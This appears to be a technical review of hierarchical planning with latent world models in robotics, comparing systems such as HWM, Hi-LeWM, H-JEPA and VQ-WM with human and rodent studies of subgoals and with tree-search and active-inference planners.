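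Differences between episodes accounted for 75% of the variation in the codes for DROID and 28% for Cube. Swapping the actions in a clip for those of another episode changed the collapsed models' predictions by less than 5%, so these models were almost useless for choosing between actions.

The remedy was a third term in the training loss, called inverse dynamics. A small network takes two consecutive codes and predicts the action the robot took between them. If the codes contain only the background, they are identical and provide no information about the action. The encoder therefore has to record how the arm moved to reduce the prediction error. At higher levels, the network predicts the macro-action instead.

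DROID has no suitable simulator, so the researchers compared the planned path of the robot's hand with the path the human operator chose. On their scale, 100% is an exact match, 0% is as good as not moving, and a negative score is worse than not moving. In one set of runs without the extra term, a flat model peaked at 8% and ended at −81%. With the term, a flat model reached 31%. An alternative that rewarded change in the codes over time made the predictions respond to actions again, but its plans were never clearly better than not moving.

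With the extra term, hierarchy also helped here. A two-level H-JEPA planned paths closer to the operator's than the flat model did, with less computation, and it outperformed the single-space version of HWM. These scores cover 16 clips of picking up and placing objects, and the robot never carried out the plans. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same measure in Cube, where they could see the outcome, every plan below a certain score failed to lift the cube, but most of the plans above it failed too.

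## A hierarchy that made planning worse

HWM and H-JEPA both solved more Push-T tasks with two levels than with one. Caselli and colleagues tried to get the same benefit with little compute. They froze the 18 million parameters of LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small flat world model that already worked, and trained an upper level of 12.5 million parameters on top of it. For Push-T, this training took under eight hours on one graphics processor.

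The combined planner, Hi-LeWM, plans the same way HWM does, using the cross-entropy method at both levels. Each of its macro-actions consists of 32 numbers.

| Distance to goal | Flat LeWM | Hi-LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 50 steps | 52.7% | 38.7% |
| 75 steps | 18.0% | 15.3% |

Each success rate is an average over three runs of 50 episodes with the best settings found. The differences at 25 and 75 steps could be chance, but the 14-point loss at 50 steps is less likely to be. The researchers also report more settings for the hierarchy than for the flat planner, and taking the best of more attempts should have favoured the hierarchy.

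The flat planner left room for improvement. On 50-step tasks, it succeeded 52.7% of the time when it looked 25 steps ahead, but only 22.0% when it looked all the way to the goal. On 75-step tasks, it succeeded 18.0% of the time when it looked 25 steps ahead, 10.7% at 50 steps and 3.3% at 75. A planner that works best over 25 steps should benefit from subgoals about that far away.

### Finding the fault

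The fault could lie in the lower level, the upper predictor or the search. To test the lower level, Caselli and colleagues replaced the upper level's subgoals with the codes of later images from the same recording. Success on 50-step tasks rose to 73.3%, about 20 percentage points above the flat planner's rate. The frozen lower level could therefore follow good subgoals, though it still failed about a quarter of the time.

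They then ran the upper predictor for two macro-actions and measured how far each predicted code was from the recorded one.

| Macro-actions | Error at first waypoint | Error at second waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, second prediction starts from the true first waypoint | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Recorded, second prediction starts from the first prediction | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

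With recorded macro-actions, the error grows as usual, from 0.081 to 0.216. When the search chooses the macro-actions, the first prediction is more than four times as far from the recorded waypoint, but the second almost coincides with the goal.

That second prediction is too good to trust. The recorded actions did lead to the goal, but the model predicts that they would miss it by 0.216. The search found macro-actions that the model predicts would miss by only a twentieth as much. Since the model's errors are around 0.2, most of this apparent improvement is probably error that happens to point towards the goal.

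A large error at the first waypoint could mean that the search had found a different, equally good route. To check, the researchers trained a network to turn latent codes back into pictures. Codes predicted from recorded macro-actions gave clear pictures, but the subgoals chosen by the search gave blurred ones that didn't show the block in a definite place. When the agent aimed for these subgoals, it did not reach a useful position.

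### How a search exploits a model's errors

Suppose 1,500 candidate plans would all end at a distance of 1.0 from the goal, and the model's estimates of that distance have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the 1,500 estimates will be about 0.33, although that plan is no better than the others. With ten candidates, the lowest would be about 0.69. Choosing the lowest estimate therefore favours plans whose distance the model greatly underestimates, and searching more candidates makes this worse.

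The cross-entropy method adds to the problem because each round samples near the best-scoring sequences from the previous round. On 50-step tasks, Hi-LeWM's upper level draws 1,500 sequences in each of 40 rounds, so it has many chances to drift towards macro-actions with far too favourable predictions.

A macro-action also leaves more room for such errors than a primitive action. A push is two numbers within a known range, and the recordings contain many similar pushes. A macro-action is 32 numbers, and during training the upper predictor received only combinations that came from real movements, so training did nothing to make its predictions accurate for other combinations. If the real combinations covered half the range of each number independently, they would fill about one part in four billion of the space.

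Hi-LeWM also plans worse because its search scores only the last predicted code, while the lower level uses only the first as its subgoal. With two macro-actions, the first code can therefore be meaningless as long as the second macro-action appears to lead from there to the goal. With one macro-action, the scored code is also the subgoal, and this setting reached 89.3% on 25-step tasks, compared with 28.0% for two. But a plan with only one macro-action no longer divides the task into successive parts.

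Many of Hi-LeWM's coarse plans cannot be carried out, so it lacks the downward refinement property from classical planning. A classical planner would discover that such a plan fails and backtrack, but Hi-LeWM doesn't check, so the agent pushes the block towards a position it can't reach.

### Keeping the search near real movements

To fix the problem, Caselli and colleagues start with a bank of macro-action sequences encoded from the training recordings. Each candidate is a sequence from the bank plus a small random change. The cross-entropy method adjusts only the distribution of these changes, so the search stays close to recorded movements. The resulting subgoals decoded into sharper images, and the agent came closer to reaching them.

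The researchers also tried committing to a fixed sequence of subgoals. The upper level plans once at the start of the episode, and the agent switches to the next subgoal after a set time. The lower level still replans as new images arrive.

In all the following results, the upper level plans two macro-actions, which makes the effects of the two changes easier to see.

| Distance | Search | Upper level replans | Fixed sequence |
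|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | free | 28.0% | 90.7% |
| 25 steps | near recorded movements | 28.7% | 70.7% |
| 50 steps | free | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| 50 steps | near recorded movements | 34.7% | 64.0% |
| 75 steps | free | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 75 steps | near recorded movements | 32.7% | 22.0% |

On 50-step tasks, neither change was enough alone, but together they reached 64.0%, 11.3 points above the flat planner. On 75-step tasks, the restricted search with replanning did best, at 32.7%, 14.7 points above the flat planner. No version beat the flat planner at 25 steps.

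Caselli and colleagues suggest that at intermediate distances the search can find a coherent sequence of subgoals, but repeated replanning disrupts it. A fixed sequence avoids this but can't correct a bad prediction. At 75 steps the upper level has to predict further ahead, so its second subgoal is more likely to be wrong by the time the agent turns to it.

The results at 25 steps suggest another reason why replanning can hurt. The upper level always plans two macro-actions and sends the agent towards the end of the first, so each new plan adds another intermediate stop and the agent may never aim for the goal itself. This would be a serious handicap close to the goal, and would explain why a fixed sequence raised success from 28.0% to 90.7% even with a free search. When the goal is far away, the agent needs an intermediate stop, so replanning does less harm and can correct mistakes. Zhang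 and colleagues avoid the problem by shortening H-JEPA's horizon as the episode goes on. Caselli and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their fixed sequences also had only two subgoals, and a longer one might have worked better at 75 steps.

The repaired results are the best of eight settings at each distance, so they are probably somewhat lucky. The next best settings with the restricted search reached 48.7% at 50 steps and 25.3% at 75. A user would also have to know the distance to the goal in advance to choose a method, because the best method at 50 steps did poorly at 75.

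In a separate comparison, the researchers limited the upper level to a fixed vocabulary of learned macro-actions. With 128 macro-actions, success at 75 steps was 34%, compared with 20% when macro-actions could take any value. With only 16, success fell to 20%, probably because 16 were too few to express the movements the task needs. Describing each macro-action with 8 numbers instead of 32 made no difference. The size of the space therefore seems to matter less than whether the macro-actions in it correspond to real movements.

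The damage was also specific to Push-T. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Hi-LeWM with a free search reached 66.7% at 75 steps, while the flat planner reached 53.3%. Hi-LeWM used a single macro-action there, so the search had no unscored subgoal to distort.

### Why HWM did better on the same task

On 75-step Push-T tasks, HWM's hierarchy raised success from 17% to 61%. Freezing the lower level probably doesn't explain why Hi-LeWM did so much worse. HWM also used a frozen image encoder on this task, and Caselli and colleagues found no measurable gain from training both of their levels together. The amount of search doesn't explain it either, since on 50-step tasks the two systems' upper levels drew the same number of sequences for the same number of rounds.

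*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* and the Hi-LeWM study do differ in several other ways:

| | HWM | Hi-LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained network | small network trained as part of LeWM |
| Latent code | a separate code for each patch of the image | 192 numbers for the whole image |
| Upper predictor | 75 million parameters | under 12.5 million |
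| Training of the upper level | 500 passes through the data | up to 15 |
| Search over macro-actions | limited to the range seen in training | free, until the repair |
| Macro-actions planned at 50 steps | 4 | 1 or 2 in the best settings |

Nobody has varied these one at a time. The limits on the search can't be the whole explanation, because Hi-LeWM reached only 32.7% at 75 steps when similar limits were added. Caselli and colleagues point to the larger model behind HWM and warn against reading their result as a general limitation of hierarchy.

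H-JEPA is a closer comparison because its lowest level has the same design as LeWM and its search also stays within the range of the training macro-actions. On 75-step Push-T tasks, its second level raised performance only from 40% to 45%. This small gain fits the idea that a compact code for the whole image limits how much hierarchy can help on this task, but it is weak evidence because H-JEPA differs from HWM in many other ways.

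The flat baselines differ even more. Zhang and colleagues' flat LeWM solved 40% of the 75-step tasks within 90 steps, while Caselli and colleagues' solved 18% within 150. The two groups used different sets of tasks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But Zhang and colleagues also searched by gradient descent and shortened the horizon as the episode went on. The 22-point difference is larger than the gain from the repaired hierarchy, so a better search at a single level might have helped as much as adding a second level.

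### Grouping states by what the controller can reach

*Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the problem of subgoals that the lower level can't reach. Its system, VQ-WM, restricts the upper level to a fixed list of recorded states, selected according to what the controller can do. The controller is a network that takes the codes of the current image and a target and outputs an action without searching.

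Their measure is first-passage time, the number of actions the controller takes before it first comes close to the target. They estimate it by running the controller inside a learned world model, and treat a target as unreachable if the controller hasn't arrived within a set limit. First-passage time depends on direction. For example, a robot may take much longer to rebuild a tower than to knock it over.

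VQ-WM builds its list of representative states by repeatedly adding the recorded state that the controller can reach from the most states not yet covered. When the list covers the whole dataset, each recorded state joins the group whose representative the controller reaches soonest. A second network learns which groups follow which. To plan, VQ-WM uses breadth-first search to find the path through the fewest groups, and the controller then heads for each representative on that path in turn.

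The main test was a four-disk Tower of Hanoi on a real robot arm, which takes 15 moves. VQ-WM learned from recordings of random legal moves, with no demonstrations of the full puzzle. Over 18 trials, it completed 100% of the puzzle. It took less than a second to plan about five minutes of movement. Two large pretrained robot policies, trained on excerpts of up to five moves, completed 5% and 3% of it.

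A flat planner with a pretrained world model made no progress even on tasks that needed only one move. When the researchers gave it six hand-picked subgoal images per move, it completed 94% of a single move but only 27% of the full puzzle. As with the recorded subgoals in Hi-LeWM, the lower level could complete much of the task once it was given good subgoals.

In a simulated version of the puzzle, grouping states by first-passage time led to success in about 90% of trials, compared with 40% for grouping them by the distance between their latent codes. However, the two versions also differ in when they move on to the next target. The first does so after the predicted number of actions, while the second does so when the current code is close enough to the target's. Some of the 50-point gap may therefore come from better timing.

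VQ-WM worked well with roughly 250 to 2,000 groups. Four disks on three pegs have only 3⁴ = 81 legal arrangements, so most of the groups presumably distinguish arm positions and stages of a move. With too few groups, VQ-WM merged different disk arrangements and produced plans that could not be carried out. With too many, the recordings contained too few examples of each transition to learn from.

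The search also still had to stay near the data, even with grouping by reachability. For the experiment with short recordings, the researchers trained the upper predictor to recognise transitions that never occurred in the recordings, and excluded those transitions from the search.

On the simulated cube-lifting task from the H-JEPA experiments, VQ-WM succeeded 73% of the time and H-JEPA 60%. On a task with several objects, including a drawer and a window, VQ-WM reached 75% and the best competing planner 47%. VQ-WM uses a large pretrained image encoder while H-JEPA learns its own, so the encoder may account for part of the difference between the two.

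VQ-WM did worst on a simulated walking robot that had to match a target pose. It succeeded 22% of the time from images alone and 97% of the time when the controller also received joint readings. A better list of subgoals doesn't help much if the controller can't sense what it needs to control. VQ-WM also planned only once per episode, so the experiments did not test whether it can recover when an accident, such as a dropped disk, makes the rest of the plan useless.

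### Predicting the effect of a whole skill

Hi-LeWM's macro-actions are arbitrary stretches of movement that can start or end in the middle of a push. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) instead makes each upper-level step a complete skill, such as picking up a block and stacking it on another. A policy trained on demonstrations generates all 256 motor commands for the skill at once. For each skill, the world model predicts only the scene after everything has come to rest.

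In simulation, a robot arm had to rearrange six blocks. The researchers set 100 tasks for each difficulty from one required skill to fourteen and compared several ways of telling the policy which skill to perform:

- With hand-written labels that name the skill, the block and its destination, the planner solved 93% to 96% of tasks that needed up to six skills.
- With a learned code that picks out a block and a destination, it solved 92% of one-skill tasks. On tasks of two to five skills, it kept between half and three quarters of the labels' success rate.
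- With a learned code that doesn't refer to particular objects, it solved 79% of one-skill tasks but only 5% of six-skill tasks.
- With only the random input from which the policy generates its movements, it solved 8% of one-skill tasks and none of the longer ones.

A flat planner with the same kind of world model needed 38 predictions to cover one skill. It solved 1% of the one-skill tasks and none of the harder ones, even with a longer horizon or more computation.

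Much of the labels' advantage came from hand-written rules about which skills are possible in each situation, such as not moving a block that has another on top. Without the rules, success fell by 10 to 47 points, depending on the difficulty. The object-based code used a learned filter for the same purpose, and removing it lowered success by only 2 to 13 points. The world model mattered too, since choosing at random among the possible skills solved no tasks. All the versions need demonstrations already divided into complete skills.

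Beyond six skills, even the labelled version became unreliable because the search missed good plans that the model scored well. This is almost the opposite of Hi-LeWM's problem, where the search finds bad plans that the model scores too well. On a fourteen-skill task, the predicted distance to the goal was between 7 and 20 for the best plan and about 300 for random ones. The planner builds plans one skill at a time and keeps the 32 partial plans that come closest to the goal. To swap two towers, the robot first has to set some blocks aside, which may bring the scene no closer to the goal, so the planner drops those plans before the benefit appears.

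Keeping 256 partial plans instead of 32 did not help. In one fourteen-skill layout, the planner succeeded in 87% of trials because setting blocks aside reduced the predicted distance to the goal from the fourth skill onwards. But a search that ranks unfinished plans by that distance can discard a detour, even when whole skills make it only a few decisions long. The flat planner on the Franka arm failed for a similar reason when it had to move away from the target to fetch the cup.

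## Evidence from people and animals

The search calculations imply that a planner with limited computation should split a long task at places that make the pieces easy to plan. To test whether people do this, psychologists have had them find their way around small networks of places. A computer could search these networks exhaustively in an instant, but people often have to hold the network in memory while they plan.

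### Planning through bottlenecks

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, define the best way to divide a network as the one that lets an agent find the best routes in the fewest trial-and-error attempts, averaged over all the trips it may have to make. When tightly connected regions are joined by narrow links, this usually means dividing the network at the links. A bad division can make learning slower than no division. In a simulated set of rooms, an agent with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned faster than an agent with no routines, but one with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either.

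In their first experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations without seeing a map, by answering questions about which locations were next to each other. The town had two halves joined by a single link. Before making any deliveries, each person chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After adjusting for chance, people chose the two locations at the ends of the link 4.4 times as often as the others. They had evidently found the bottleneck from local information alone. But a flat planner who knew the town would also choose one of those locations, because a stop there saves the most steps.

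The other experiments tested planning more directly. Ten people had to name any one location on the shortest route between two others, and they strongly tended to name the bottleneck. Another 21 people judged whether a given location was on the shortest route, and they gave correct answers faster when it was the bottleneck. Both results are consistent with people deciding where to cross between regions before working out the steps within them.

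Finally, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi problems that had two equally short solutions, one that moved the largest disk once and one that moved it twice. The best division of this puzzle has one region for each position of the largest disk, so a hierarchical planner should prefer to move that disk once. Seventeen people usually moved it once and seven usually moved it twice. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

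### Divisions that cause detours

If people plan over regions, a misleading division should make them choose worse routes. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues tested this in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020). In their theory, people infer regions from how places are connected, which trips they often make and which places give similar rewards.

In one experiment, 87 people travelled around a circular subway line with ten stations. A circle has no natural dividing points, so the researchers used training trips to suggest some. Three-quarters of these trips ran from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 or from 10 to 7, which should lead people to group stations 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. The test trip, from station 6 to station 1, took five stops in either direction, but the route through station 5 crossed one boundary between groups and the route through station 7 crossed two.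 Fifty-eight of the 87 people set off towards station 5.

The researchers then removed station 10, which made the route through station 7 one stop shorter than the other. After similar training, 53 of 78 people still started along the longer route. But people who had practised only random trips did not clearly prefer the shorter route either, so many participants may not have learned the network.

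A later experiment removed this doubt by keeping the whole map on the screen. Across two control groups, 43 of 178 people (24%) set off the longer way, compared with 52 of 119 (44%) of those given misleading training. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people's abstractions can lead them to take longer routes, although the longer route added only one stop. People whose training was designed to suggest a helpful division did no better than the control groups.

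Tomov and colleagues' model had predicted that about two-thirds of the misled group would take the longer way. They suggest that some people, with the map in view, searched it without using regions. That would fit the cost argument, since a ring of nine stations requires very little search.

Another result fits the cost argument less well. The researchers gave 174 people a ring of ten gold mines in which neighbouring mines formed groups with equal rewards. On a trip to a fixed destination, 102 people (59%) chose the direction that crossed fewer group boundaries, even though the rewards along the way did not count and did not affect how hard the route was to plan. People may therefore group places for other reasons, such as predicting rewards, and then use the same groups for planning.

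### Trading a longer route for less planning

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, include the computation needed for planning in their theory. In their example, someone has to get from work to the post office and doesn't know the way, but knows how to get to a café and from there to the post office. Going via the café may take longer, but it needs less planning.

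The theory scores a set of possible subgoals, Z, in three steps. The score for planning from a place s to a subgoal z is

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) × [ −|π| − t ],

where |π| is the length of the route π that the search finds and t is the time the search takes. The sum averages over the routes and times that a given search method could produce. The best value of a trip to a goal g is then

V(s) = max over z in Z or z = g of [ R(s, z) + V(z) ], with V(g) = 0.

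The value of a set of subgoals Z is the average of V over all the trips a person might have to make. The best set has the highest average.

Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the café takes two legs of 5 steps each. With two options per step, and one unit of time for each sequence searched, the direct route scores −8 − 2⁸ = −264. The route via the café scores much higher, at −10 − 2 × 2⁵ = −74. If each sequence took only a hundredth of a unit, the direct route would score slightly higher, at −10.56 compared with −10.64. The formula has no adjustable weight between steps and search time, so it can't be tuned to fit people's choices.

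The best subgoals also depend on the search method. A subgoal can make a random walk take longer, because the walk might have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. Iterative deepening fitted people best. It searches one step ahead, then starts again and searches two steps ahead, and so on. This repeats a lot of work but needs little memory.

Earlier experiments had mostly used networks with an obvious bottleneck, for which the competing theories make the same predictions. Correa and colleagues sampled 30 networks with more varied structures, each with eight places, and tested 806 people, about 27 per network. Each person made 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones, and then answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals. The table shows how well each theory predicted the answers when the question explicitly asked for a subgoal. The score is twice the gain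 in log likelihood over random choice, so higher is better.

| Theory | What makes a good subgoal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | it is on many shortest routes | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | it gives short routes with little search | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | same, with another search method | 4,413 |
| Solway and colleagues | it is on a boundary of the division that describes the best routes most briefly | 3,930 |
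| Tomov and colleagues | it is on a boundary between densely connected groups | 3,679 |
| Visit counts | the person has often been there | 3,223 |
| Degree centrality | it has many neighbours | 2,534 |
| QCut | it is where a spectral method splits the network | 1,504 |
| Planning cost, random walk | it shortens a random search | 687 |

Planning cost with iterative deepening did better than the theories of Solway and Tomov. The comparison may be slightly unfair to those two theories, because both divide a network into groups, which Correa and colleagues had to translate into subgoals.

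Betweenness centrality predicted participants' answers best. Across all 11,117 connected networks of eight places, its predictions are similar to those of the planning-cost theory, so people may use it as a shortcut. But calculating it exactly requires knowing the shortest routes between every pair of places, which participants are unlikely to have worked out. They could have estimated it from how often they had visited each place, but the short trips were designed to make visit counts misleading, and visit counts predicted the answers less well. It is therefore still unknown how people find central places.

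People's stated subgoals were modestly related to the routes they had taken. When a trip had several shortest routes, the one people had chosen passed through the subgoal they later stated 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions had also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would choose any without prompting.

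### Leaving obstacles out

People can also simplify a task by ignoring parts of it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified version a construal, and score it as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here c is the set of details a person includes, |c| is how many there are, and U(π_c) is how well the resulting plan works in the real task. If each step lowers U(π_c) by one, an obstacle is worth including only if including it saves more than one step. Someone who leaves the couch out of their plan for crossing a living room may plan more easily but then trip over it.

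The researchers had 161 people move a dot through twelve fully visible mazes, each with seven obstacles, so nobody had to discover the layout. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory included. The result was the same when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, so that they had to plan the whole route in advance.

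Ratings of one's own awareness are indirect evidence, so another experiment tested memory. It used mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose which was real. They were less accurate and less confident about obstacles that the construal theory predicted they would leave out when planning. A statistical model combined the theory's predictions with ten other predictors, such as visual features and measures based on heuristic search. Removing the theory's predictions worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

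The errors in this test were errors of memory, not wrong turns, and forgetting an irrelevant obstacle does no harm once the maze is solved. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same theory to driving, where an omission can do harm. A driver who considers only the car being overtaken may hit another car in the passing lane. The paper also notes that earlier tests used simple, discrete tasks.

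In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the maze data and ran a new eye-tracking experiment. People were again more aware of relevant obstacles, but they also tended to notice irrelevant ones nearby. An obstacle's awareness rating rose with the ratings of its nearest neighbours and fell with those of the most distant obstacles, even after the researchers accounted for its usefulness. Ratings were closer to the theory's predictions when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze. The researchers compare attention to a spotlight that lights up an area rather than individual objects.

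A spotlight may also be easier to use than the exact theory. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 possible construals, and finding the best one by brute force means planning a route for each, which would take more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues test whether people's construals look optimal but leave open how people find them.

The maze results also do not show a hierarchy. In this theory, the simplified task has the same positions and moves as the full one and differs only in the effects of the obstacles. People in these experiments could therefore leave out half the obstacles and still plan the route one small move at a time.

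### Two models of rodent experiments

In animals, researchers can record from individual neurons and interrupt their activity. Two active inference models use a two-level planner to explain experiments of this kind. The lower level is a map of the maze, which the modellers associate with the hippocampus, and the upper level tracks the stage of the task, which they associate with the frontal cortex. The modellers compared their simulations with published animal data.

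In *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2024), Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues simulate a maze with three parallel corridors. To get food, an animal has to visit them in the order left, centre, right, centre. The centre is always the correct choice after a side corridor, but after the centre the animal has to remember which side it came from. In 2012, Jadhav and colleagues disrupted sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, while rodents were at the decision points. The animals got worse at choosing a side corridor but could still return to the centre.

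The intact simulated agent was almost perfect at returning to the centre and more than 80% correct at choosing a side. When the modellers stopped its upper level from carrying its belief about the task forward in time, it chose sides at chance but returned to the centre as reliably as before. The animals showed the same pattern, but so should any planner that loses its record of where it came from, whether or not it is hierarchical.

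Den Bakker and colleagues (2022) taught animals three alternation rules and disrupted the prefrontal cortex immediately after ripples. The table compares the animals' behaviour with that of a disrupted agent that had learned three rules.

| Behaviour | Animals | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alternation | 35% | 17% |
| Alternation by another rule | 20% | 14% |
| Back and forth between two corridors | 15% | 38% |
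| Circling through all three | 10% | 17% |

The simulation produces all four patterns, but it goes back and forth more than twice as often as the animals and alternates correctly half as often. How often it produces each pattern depends partly on habits formed in training. Cutting off all messages from the lower level to the upper one made the simulated animal keep returning to the same corridor. The modellers predict the same effect in real animals, but nobody had tested this.

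Van de Maele and colleagues acknowledge that a single map combining places and task stages could in principle solve these mazes. They prefer two levels partly because disrupting the prefrontal cortex tends to impair an animal's ability to follow rules but not its sense of place. Two levels are also practical because learning a new rule in a familiar maze requires changing only the upper one.

*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model from the same group, about how animals reuse what they have learned. In the paper, a "schema" is the order of a task without its locations. The animal data come from El-Gaby and colleagues, who trained rodents to visit four goals, A, B, C and D, in a repeating order. The goals moved to new places between blocks of trials. After finding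 D in a new arrangement, the animals quickly headed back to A, which suggests that they had learned the cycle itself.

In the simulation, the upper level learned the cycle from a single arrangement, and a separate table linked each goal to a location. For 39 new arrangements, the agent only had to relearn this table, and it came close to the best possible reward. An agent without a schema, trained on all 40 arrangements, earned about as much on average but failed to settle on a solution in three. Both agents had two levels and the same lower-level map, so the comparison shows the benefit of a reusable schema, not hierarchy.

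El-Gaby and colleagues also recorded neurons in the frontal cortex. Many of them responded to how far the animal had progressed towards its next goal, regardless of which goal it was or how far away. The simulation has no neurons, so the modellers rescaled the agent's estimated distance from its current goal and found that the result rises in a similar way as the agent approaches each goal. But this quantity comes from the lower level, so a flat agent heading for the same goal could produce it too.

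The model's upper level also differs from the recordings. It represents "goal A" in the same way in every arrangement. El-Gaby and colleagues found no rodent neurons that did this, although another study reported such neurons in monkeys. Van de Maele and colleagues describe their comparison with the recordings as qualitative. The animals' behaviour and recordings are evidence that rodents learn the structure of a task separately from its locations, but they don't show that rodents plan with two levels of active inference or that doing so saves them any search.

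### Explanations without a hierarchy

Some simpler explanations of the human results can be ruled out. In the subway experiment, people might have moved from station 6 to station 5 because they had often travelled from 5 to 6. To test this, Tomov and colleagues changed the training so that the route through station 7 crossed fewer boundaries, without making trips between 6 and 7 more common than trips between 6 and 5. By the end of training, 75 of 127 people chose station 7, and the preference reversed when the training changed again. The effect was small, but simple association doesn't predict it. The researchers argue that a successor representation, like the one Rangarajan and Rao's agent learned, doesn't predict it either.

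Tomov and colleagues note that a preference for staying within a familiar group of stations could instead explain some of their results. Someone with that preference would choose the same first move as a hierarchical planner without planning the rest of the trip, and the researchers usually stopped the test trip after the first move.

*A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making* considers another possibility, that planning means satisfying several constraints at once. In its maze task, the best first move depends on both a wall near the start and one near the goal. A person who weighs both walls together, without first choosing a subgoal and then a way to reach it, should be influenced by both when making that move.

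People may also divide tasks for reasons other than the cost of search. *Planning to be incremental*, a study of how people plan speech, points out that grouping items helps people remember a long sequence. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* tested whether people make decisions in stages because they can't follow several streams of evidence at once, using a task in which people had to track four moving balls in parallel. Limits on memory or attention could produce the same subgoals as a limit on search, especially in networks of eight or ten places.

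None of these experiments measures planning depth. Choices and response times can show that people's plans depend on how they group places, but not how many steps a person looked ahead. Correa and colleagues say that search methods are also hard to infer from movement, because most planning happens before a person moves. They suggest asking people to think aloud, tracking which information they look at, or recording brain activity. A more direct test of whether people choose subgoals to reduce search would leave the network unchanged and make planning harder, for instance with a strict time limit. If they do, they should accept longer detours through places they know when planning is harder.

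## Other ways to plan over long horizons

A hierarchy reduces b^d by making each choice cover more time, so each search needs fewer steps. A planner can also leave most branches unexamined, stop early and estimate what lies beyond, work backwards from the goal, or act from a learned policy without searching. It can even use an abstraction and still search in full detail, using the coarse solution only as a guide.

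### Searching only the promising branches

Monte Carlo tree search builds a small part of the full tree, one expansion at a time. Starting from the present, the planner follows the most promising action at each node until it reaches one it hasn't expanded. It predicts and scores the result of every action from there, then passes the best score back to the nodes along the path. After a fixed number of expansions, it usually takes the action it has tried most often from the starting node.

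Champion, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Branching Time Active Inference*, apply this search to expected free energy. They treat the future as a part of the generative model that grows during planning, with a new state for each action sequence the planner examines. At each node, the planner follows the action j with the highest value of

U(j) = −G(j) + C × √(ln n / n(j)).

Here G(j) is the average expected free energy found after action j, n(j) is the number of visits to that action, n is the number of visits to the node, and C sets how much the planner explores. Suppose one action has a G of 1.0 after 16 visits and another has a G of 1.5 after 4 visits. With C = 2.4, their values are 0.04 and 0.58, so the planner tries the second action again although its average is worse so far.

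An empirical study by Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2021), also called *Branching Time Active Inference*, tested the method on a task full of traps. Of the seven actions available at the start, five are obviously bad. The other two lead to paths that look equally good until the shorter one ends, after which every state is bad. At each step along a path, six of the seven actions lead off it to a bad state. A standard active inference agent has to score every possible plan of the length needed to reveal the trap.

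| Steps needed | Possible plans | Standard agent | Branching-time agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 343 | 14.8 s | 0.11 s, 10 expansions |
| 5 | 16,807 | 1,177 s | 0.19 s, 10 expansions |
| 8 | 5,764,801 | ran out of memory | 0.84 s, 20 expansions |

Twenty expansions create only 140 future states. Some of the time difference may come from the software, since the standard agent ran in MATLAB and the other in C++, but a faster language would not remove the exponential growth in memory.

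The task suits tree search because the agent can recognize most bad branches immediately. On the hardest version, though, the agent chose the right path only about half the time with 10 or 15 expansions. In a maze where every first move increased the straight-line distance to the exit, it never left the start with 10 or 15 expansions but always reached the exit with 20. The longer a good route looks bad, the more search the agent needs.

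Tree search needs no macro-states or macro-actions, which helps when a problem is unfamiliar and has no obvious divisions. A hierarchy is more useful when each step has many plausible options whose consequences appear only much later.

A planner can also sample whole plans instead of building a tree. *AXIOM* (2025), an active inference agent that learns simple games, keeps a probability for each action at each future step. It samples plans from these probabilities, scores them and shifts the probabilities towards the best. Unlike the cross-entropy method, it runs this cycle only once per planning step and carries the result forward as a moving average. Because the probabilities for each future step are separate, the method can mix steps from incompatible plans. If "left, left" and "right, right" both avoid an obstacle, the agent may give each direction a probability of one half at both steps,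 and half its samples will then combine left with right.

### Planning over future beliefs

In the earlier example with two doors and a sign, reading the sign only adds a step for an agent that has to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance. Reading it helps only if the plan can depend on what the sign shows, so that the agent goes north if it shows the north door and south otherwise.

Sophisticated inference evaluates such conditional plans. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, describe it as moving from the question "what would happen if I did that?" to what the agent would then believe. For each action and each possible observation, the planner works out its updated belief and the best way to continue. The score is

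G(o, a) = risk + ambiguity + E[ G(o′, a′) ],

where o is the present observation, a is the next action, and the average covers the observations o′ that could follow and the actions a′ the agent would then be likely to take.

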